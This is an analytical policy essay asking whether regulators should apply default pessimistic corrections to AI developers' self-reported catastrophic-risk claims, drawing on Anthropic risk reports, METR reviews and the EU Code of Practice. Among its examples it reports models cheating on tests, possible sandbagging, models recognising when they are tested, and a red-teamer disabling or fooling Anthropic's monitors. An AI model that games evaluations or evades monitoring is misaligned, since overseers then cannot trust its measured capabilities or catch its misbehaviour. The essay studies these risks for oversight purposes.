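# Should regulators apply default pessimistic adjustments to developer-reported AI safety claims?

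## What a default pessimistic adjustment is

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also judge how dangerous those systems are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, weigh the results against the precautions they have taken, and publish a conclusion. Regulators and the public must then decide how much to rely on it. Under a default pessimistic adjustment, the regulator treats every such conclusion as somewhat too favourable and corrects it towards higher risk by a fixed rule, without first showing that the conclusion is wrong. A developer can get a smaller correction by providing good enough evidence. Regulators of chemicals and banks have long worked in roughly this way. Whether the practice suits AI depends on what kinds of claims developers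 make and why those claims go wrong.

### How developers assess their own models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out one such procedure. Staff with expertise in the subject assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the report after approval. Their consent is required only when the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the company withholds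 so much of the report that the public could not judge its conclusion, though the trust can request a review at other times.

A developer need not be acting in bad faith to know more about its model than a regulator does. It has the model, the test results and many of the specialists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside evaluations, and that assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks.

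The procedure produces a developer-reported safety claim, which is a statement by an AI developer about how risky its own model is. The claim may be a number, a rating in words, or a finding that the model has not crossed a risk threshold, meaning a level of risk or capability at which the developer must take further precautions or stop. Anthropic mostly uses ratings. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gave "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by its own models and for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. OpenAI reports against thresholds, and its findings are not always in its own favour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra puts the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach it.

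Numbers are scarcer, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to multiply them. Anthropic's August 2026 report comes close to arithmetic in its treatment of misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's reconstruction of the argument, lays it out, the company treats the expected harm from each kind of misalignment as a product:

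expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The entries, however, are words, so a regulator can't multiply them by ten. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, they are "high", "low" and "low". For hidden and pervasive misalignment, they are "very low", a blank, and "somewhat low". A regulator would have to translate the words into numbers or move the rating up a step, from "very low" to "low". The steps are coarse. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than for earlier models, so the risk had grown without changing the label. Using numbers would not solve every problem either, because a number that is only a guess is still a guess after being multiplied by ten. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an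 essay on forecasts of catastrophe, points out that such a guess can still be trusted more than a verbal rating.

Executives use these claims first, when deciding whether to approve releases. Employees, outside reviewers, journalists and legislators read them too. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to challenge its account of model-testing incidents that had gone unnoticed for about three months. A regulator uses the claims more narrowly, to tell whether a model stays within a limit.

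### Why a claim may be too favourable

Optimism bias is the tendency of people who plan or build something to underestimate its costs, delays or risks while believing what they report. In AI, it is likely to affect the last term of the product above, the share of harm that safeguards fail to stop, because developers are judging their own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a failure of this sort that lasted eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, adds that the company had not noticed the gap, and that it changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after discovering it.

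A second episode concerns monitoring. Part of Anthropic's case in August was that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied that models under test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. He added that Anthropic found out only when a similar failure at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Two oversights at one company show that a developer can overrate its safeguards in good faith, but not how often this happens or by how much, which regulators would need to know to set a fixed correction. Such a correction suits optimism bias better than any other error, provided the bias recurs at a similar size. If developers' past risk estimates had typically been too low by a factor of three, for example,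 it would be sensible to multiply the next one by three.

A developer may instead understate risk deliberately, reporting a lower risk than it believes. It has a motive to do so, since a worse rating can delay a release while competitors go ahead. But neither of those episodes looks like deceit, and OpenAI's verdict on Astra was unflattering to OpenAI. A fixed correction is also weak against deliberate understatement, because a developer willing to misstate a figure can lower it further to offset the correction.

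A developer may change the threshold instead of its risk estimate, which falls in a grey area between honest optimism and deceit. Mowshowitz expects that if a laboratory's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will modify the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and explained in its change log that the revision was meant to track the threat of concern better (Anthropic 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is too narrow because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Whether or not he is right, multiplying the reported risk does not correct for a changed threshold.

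Selective disclosure requires no false statement, because the developer can publish what looks good and leave out the rest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on the summary documents that accompany AI models, acknowledges that developers have reason to do this and warns of "safetywashing", the publication of safety metrics that do little for safety. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and requires it to mark each redaction. These grounds are legitimate, but any of them could be used to hide an embarrassing result. However, Mowshowitz was surprised by how much unflattering material Anthropic volunteered in the August report. A multiplier is a poor remedy for omissions because it scales only the evidence that is present. A preset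 value for missing evidence works better because leaving evidence out then puts the developer at a disadvantage.

Finally, a developer may accurately report the results of a poor test. If the fault is under-elicitation, meaning that the test fails to bring out what the model can do, the model will look less capable than it is. Ordinary measurement error, by contrast, goes in both directions, so a rule that only added risk would be wrong about as often as it was right in correcting it. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual causes of under-elicitation: less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than real users will have. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A weak test can hide an ability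 but will seldom show one that the model lacks, unless the model has memorised the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records an assessment that moved in the expected direction: the company first thought that Astra might reach the Critical level, and concluded after more tests that it did. A fixed correction can therefore help with under-elicitation, but the size of the underestimate changes as testing methods and models change, so a correction that fitted last year's tests may not fit this year's.

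### The forms an adjustment can take

An example makes the forms of adjustment easier to compare. A hypothetical developer reports that its model has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing a defined catastrophe, and the legal limit is 1 in 1,000. At face value, the model is well within the limit.

The simplest adjustment is a multiplier. With a factor of 10, the regulator treats a reported risk of 1 in 5,000 as 1 in 500, which is twice the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the model fails. It would fail under any factor above 5. Under a factor of 10, a developer must report 1 in 10,000 or better to pass, so cutting the limit to a tenth would have the same effect. The two policies give different results when the factor varies between developers. A developer with a better record might get a factor of 3, which would adjust the same report to about 1 in 1,667, and the model would pass.

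An added margin raises the reported risk by a fixed amount. If the regulator adds 1 in 2,000, the developer's figure rises to about 1 in 1,430 and still passes. The lowest reported risks increase by the largest proportion. A report of 1 in a million, for example, becomes roughly 1 in 2,000. Regulators can also apply margins to thresholds, where there may be no probability to multiply. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to double the pace of AI progress, and a regulator could add a margin by acting at one and a half times the old pace.

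When data are missing, the regulator can use a default value. Suppose the developer's figure of 0.2 in 1,000 leaves out the chance that someone steals the model and misuses it. The regulator adds 1 in 1,000 for that gap, the total becomes 1.2 in 1,000, and the model fails until the developer supplies evidence for a lower value.

A regulator can also set a floor on claimed risk and treat any lower claim as equal to the floor. If the floor is 1 in 2,000, the developer's claim of 1 in 5,000 counts as 1 in 2,000 and still passes. A floor below the limit can never make a single claim fail, but it can push the total over the limit when the regulator adds risks together. Three separate risks at this floor total 1.5 in 1,000.

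In the most extreme form, the regulator places the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that the model is too risky, disregards the figure of 1 in 5,000 unless evidence supports it, and rules against the developer if the evidence is insufficient. The developer would typically respond with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic leans this way in its own recommendations for the industry, where it asks a developer whose model passes a capability threshold to make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. Milder forms are usually rebuttable defaults, in which the regulator's assumption stands until the developer produces evidence good enough to replace it.

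### Bias correction and safety margin

An adjustment by a factor of 10 may not show whether the regulator is correcting for bias, adding a safety margin, or both. A bias correction is meant to bring a figure to its most likely true value, because similar figures have erred in one direction. A safety margin goes beyond that value, because the figure is uncertain and an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other.

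Suppose that claims like the hypothetical developer's have typically understated risk by a factor of 2. Correcting for that bias turns 1 in 5,000 into 1 in 2,500, and the model still passes. Now suppose that the corrected figure could be off by a factor of 5 either way, so the true risk may be anywhere from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 500. A regulator that considers wrongly approving a model worse than wrongly delaying one will act on the high end of that range, and the model fails. The total adjustment of 10 multiplies a factor of 2 based on the track record by a factor of 5 based on uncertainty and on how bad each mistake would be.

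The developer would need different evidence to reduce each part. Proof that its past claims were accurate would remove the 2 but not the 5. Better tests may reduce the 5, but an unbiased developer with poor tests would still need a margin. A bias correction also has to follow the developer's record, even when that means adjusting downwards. Some errors make a developer's model look riskier than the developer judged it to be. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected one of its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, because the summary gave alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low".

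A track record is hard to build for estimates of catastrophic risk. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000 per year, a hundred models that each run for a year have about a 98% chance of producing no catastrophe. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 82%. A hundred model-years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help distinguish an accurate estimate from one that is too low by a factor of 10. Evidence of bias has to come from more frequent events, such as safeguards that fail or abilities that testers miss.

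A safety margin does not require such a record, and developers sometimes apply one to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August after recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held that its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them, which amounts to a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. But a margin has to be measured on some scale. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for models growing between tests. In 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

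### The alternatives to a default

A regulator could take each claim at face value and act only when something goes wrong. It could check claims case by case, as the independent evaluator METR did in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) for part of Anthropic's February report. Or it could ignore the claim and test the model itself, if it can get the access, staff and computing power.

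## What outside reviews have found in AI developers' risk reports

A fixed correction would be easy to defend if people with good access had checked many developers' claims and repeatedly found them too favourable by about the same amount. Few such checks exist. METR, a nonprofit, lists five reviews of companies' risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026, and all five concern Anthropic. Each time, METR accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low or very low, but it was much less satisfied with the evidence and, in one case, with how Anthropic had worded a finding for the public.

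### Ratings that held up on weak evidence

The first reviews in the series covered sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes to a later catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) then reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised that report, so METR wrote separate reviews of the February version and the version it received on 3 March. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR again agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests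 less reassuring, and that some misbehaviour might have escaped notice.

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field was very low, relying partly on a survey about use of the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which probably tilted the summary towards its own conclusion, since a single answer matters in a small sample. METR also objected that the argument skipped a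 stage, because AI could speed up AI research a great deal before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release, namely its own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The test results are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, which is weak because a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

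So the rating was probably right, but the case for it was poor. A multiplier would have changed a rating that, as far as METR could tell, needed no correction. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would have required more work on the report. METR's response was similar. It recommended bigger surveys with finer answer options and other indicators that would give earlier warning, and it expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

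### Two views of the August report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report about two weeks apart, and the reviewers had very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. The reviewers stated that it redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor edits but didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had just raised its rating from "very low" to "low", so METR was endorsing the company's more pessimistic label.

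A more critical review came from Anthropic's own AI model, Mythos 5, which had wider access to the company's files. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model concluded that the section was largely faithful, but it criticized one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports", found that a mechanism for excluding data, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. As the model itself noted, a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. But it drew on documents that METR's reviewers had not seen,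 and a light review can't detect much of what a report leaves out.

METR had months of deeper access for the section on automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold at issue as having two parts. First, the company must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, automated research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the work at Anthropic.

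In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that the company also wrote "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR examined the private figures and found an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

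In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's estimate of the pace of AI progress, 1.97, was 1.5% below the threshold pace of 2, and nobody can measure that pace nearly so precisely. If the error could be tens of per cent in either direction, the chance that the true pace was above 2 is close to a half, or somewhat less if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. The threshold also counts what the company expects, so a pace just under 2 could qualify if the company expected it to keep rising.

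This is the clearest case in the record of a public claim that was too favourable, although the underlying number was nearly right. The problem arose when Anthropic turned an uncertain number into a finding of "not yet". The public report signalled doubt, but readers could not tell that the company's best guess was almost at the threshold. Any upward correction of more than about 1.5% would have put that indicator over the threshold, so a regulator's default adjustment would have mattered a great deal, with almost the same effect whether the factor was 1.1 or 10.

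### Measuring the acceleration

METR also tried to measure the pace itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

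Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can inspect only the evidence from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, designed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

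That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

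The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Staff gave a far higher figure when asked about themselves. In informal Slack polls, they put the effect of the best internal model on their own work at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows that it need not conflict with a doubling of overall progress. In her model, a system's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and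 she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must increase by the square of the desired acceleration, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then adjusts for good ideas becoming harder to find and gets roughly 10 times. The estimate is very uncertain, as she says. Still, "twelve times" and "twice" could both fairly describe the same company in the same month, and a correction worked out for one would be meaningless for the other.

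Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it conceded that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That may well be true, but it gives a developer the strongest reason to withhold the evidence most useful for testing its claims about automated research.

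In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The August claim of "not yet" may have been true when it was made, since the report covered models only up to 15 July and the pace may have picked up afterwards. But Anthropic reversed it less than three months later, before another report was due.

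### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and gave METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges supported the claim about independence with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were auditing.

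A month later Anthropic set out terms that meet part of the objection. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic said it would give METR employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that six people from METR would get access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the risk analysis. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and in August it reported having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The financial part of the complaint therefore looks like the weaker one. The October terms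 don't address friendships, and Anthropic can still withdraw the access.

METR said publicly that the February evidence was inadequate and that the August wording understated the pace, which a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do. But it has never rejected one of Anthropic's overall ratings, and that record is about as consistent with METR being friendly to Anthropic as with the ratings being accurate. Any bias from social ties presumably favors Anthropic, so a regulator could reasonably give METR's criticisms more weight than its endorsements.

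### Checks on other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the closest thing to a comparison between companies. METR tested models that the companies shared, wrote each company a private report, and then published an industry-wide one. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact claims about themselves before METR used them. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the project, any company could also have left silently at any point, and METR would then have treated it as never having taken part. METR warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

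OpenAI's account of GPT-5 held up in an outside review. Before the model's release in 2025, METR examined whether its test scores might understate its abilities. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. This reassurance is only partial, because the answers came from OpenAI.

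Developers did less well in tests of their safeguards. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) acknowledged that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might cover a model's written reasoning. It concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders could thus find weaknesses in both companies' monitoring within a few weeks, which supports the suspicion that developers overrate their safeguards, although neither exercise quantified how much harm would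 get through.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, so METR's list is not a full count of outside checks. But testing a model is different from grading the developer's written conclusion about it, and testing is becoming harder. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a person would take. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and that Claude Mythos Preview performed so well that METR stopped giving precise estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A regulator that wants to replace a developer's figure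 with an independent one may find that independent tests can no longer measure the most capable models precisely.

### Direction, size and selection

Most of the errors that came to light made the risk look smaller. They include the miscounted survey answer, the August wording, and the February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic raised to "low" after finding the gap in its contractors' filters. No outside reviewer found that gap, and METR's reviews covered other sections of the reports. Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so adding a margin to the risks it did consider would not have revealed the problem. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later searched some 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no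 clearly concerning misuse.

The sizes of these discrepancies are hard to compare, and there is no sensible way to average them. The February correction was a single step between verbal ratings, the August indicator was 1.5% short of a threshold, and the survey error was one answer. None of them resembles a developer reporting a tenth of the true risk, but this is limited reassurance because nobody knows the true risk of catastrophe and METR was comparing Anthropic's judgement with its own.

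Five reviews are also too few to show that wrong ratings are rare. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, and METR would always have spotted a wrong rating, finding none in five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 45% of all ratings being wrong. The reviews are not a random sample, because they all cover one company, Anthropic, which chose to let METR in. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of its own when the August report came out. Companies with worse reports have more reason to keep reviewers away, so the record may make the industry look better than it is. The record may also be unfair to Anthropic, whose mistakes are visible largely because it disclosed them or let METR look. A regulator that based its correction on the visible mistakes would penalise the developer that had been most open.

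Outsiders are not always more pessimistic than developers, or more accurate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR reported. METR eventually estimated about 2, so the developer's figure was too low and the outsiders' expectations were lower still. The outsiders' error was understandable, because someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled out that reading, but only Anthropic could see them until METR's staff went inside the company.

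## What AI law now asks of developers' risk estimates

European law already contains something close to a default pessimistic adjustment, although the developer, not the regulator, applies it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides it. A developer that signs the Code agrees to include a safety margin whenever it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. California and New York require developers to publish their methods and forbid them to lie about risk, but prescribe no adjustment.

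### The safety margin in the EU Code

Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out how a developer decides whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer first divides each risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which must lie above the level the model has reached. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may add other measures, such as risk estimates. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria, except for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable. Finally, it compares the model with the tiers, includes a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable, individually and together.

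Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The margin must suit the risk and reflect three kinds of uncertainty. First, the source of the risk may change, for instance if a model becomes more capable after its assessment. Second, the assessment may be wrong. The Code's examples here are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Third, safeguards may fail because someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

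Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a tier at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 40%. The developer thinks that better prompting could add 5 points and that the model might gain another 4 before the next assessment. That would bring it to 49%, just below the threshold. But when outsiders repeated the developer's earlier tests, they found that its scores had been 3 points too low on average. Adding those points gives 52%, which puts the model in the tier. The developer would consider doubts about safeguards afterwards, when it decides whether its precautions are strong enough for that tier.

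The Code's margin combines a 3-point bias correction with a 9-point safety margin in the strict sense. Adding them can count the same error twice. If the earlier tests came out low because of poor prompting, the 5 points already cover that fault, and 49% was the better figure. Measure 4.1 gives no guidance on how to combine the parts and does not define which assessments count as "similar". A developer could look at its own past tests or at those of the whole industry, and would prefer whichever had the better record.

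Another part of the Code could help build such a record. For each risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts usually prove right or wrong fairly soon, unlike estimates of catastrophe, so a regulator could learn how far each developer tends to err and in which direction. If models kept reaching the next tier earlier than forecast, that would be good evidence that the developer underestimates the pace of progress, but not that it overestimates how well its safeguards work.

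### What the developer reports and what it decides

A developer that has signed the European Commission's Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the market. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The developer must also describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

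Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to supply its test results, explain how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. These samples could show that a margin is too small. For example, if they showed the model failing tasks because a tool had crashed, the allowance for under-elicitation ought to be larger.

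But the developer sets both the tiers and the margin, and the Code contains no minimum, formula or example of a suitable margin. Measure 3.4 also accepts qualitative estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix entry of "probability: unlikely". A developer could call a risk "moderate" and state that the rating already allowed for uncertainty, leaving the AI Office no unadjusted estimate to compare it with. Requiring developers to report both their best estimate and the estimate after the margin would solve this without prescribing the margin's size.

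Signing the Code is also optional. Its drafters called it "a voluntary tool" in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The AI Act's duties bind a developer whether or not it signs, but a company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance by other means, which need not include a margin. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

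### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers enforce the AI Act, which contains no explicit duty to apply a margin. To penalise a developer for a missing margin, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk as the Act requires. That argument should be feasible against a signatory that reported no margin. It would be much harder to argue that a margin of 9 points should have been 12, because the Code doesn't specify a size.

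The public may not see such arguments, because EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers send to the AI Office, and the office can question a margin in correspondence without opening a public case. The office also needs staff who can judge what margin is suitable. In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters assumed that the obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but still urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

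### Margins in developers' own frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues wrote in an April 2026 survey of open problems that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins". They give no count, and the company frameworks they cite date from 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 4.1 in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It described each company's thresholds but recorded no safety margin for any of them, which supports the survey's claim for that year.

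Most of those thresholds were stated in words, not numbers. The exception was xAI, which required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A regulator could easily add a margin to such numbers, for instance by requiring fewer than 1 in 40. But the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had not linked its numbers to any particular threat, so nobody could work out how much the margin would reduce the risk.

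Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a margin of sorts. The company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the distance between the two a "safety buffer". The buffer allows for abilities that grow after a test, one of the uncertainties in the EU Code, but the company gives no size for it and can widen or narrow it. When a model reaches an alert threshold and Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may respond by "updating the alert threshold". That may be sensible if the threshold was too low, but it also means that the buffer can shrink just when a model has reached the alert threshold.

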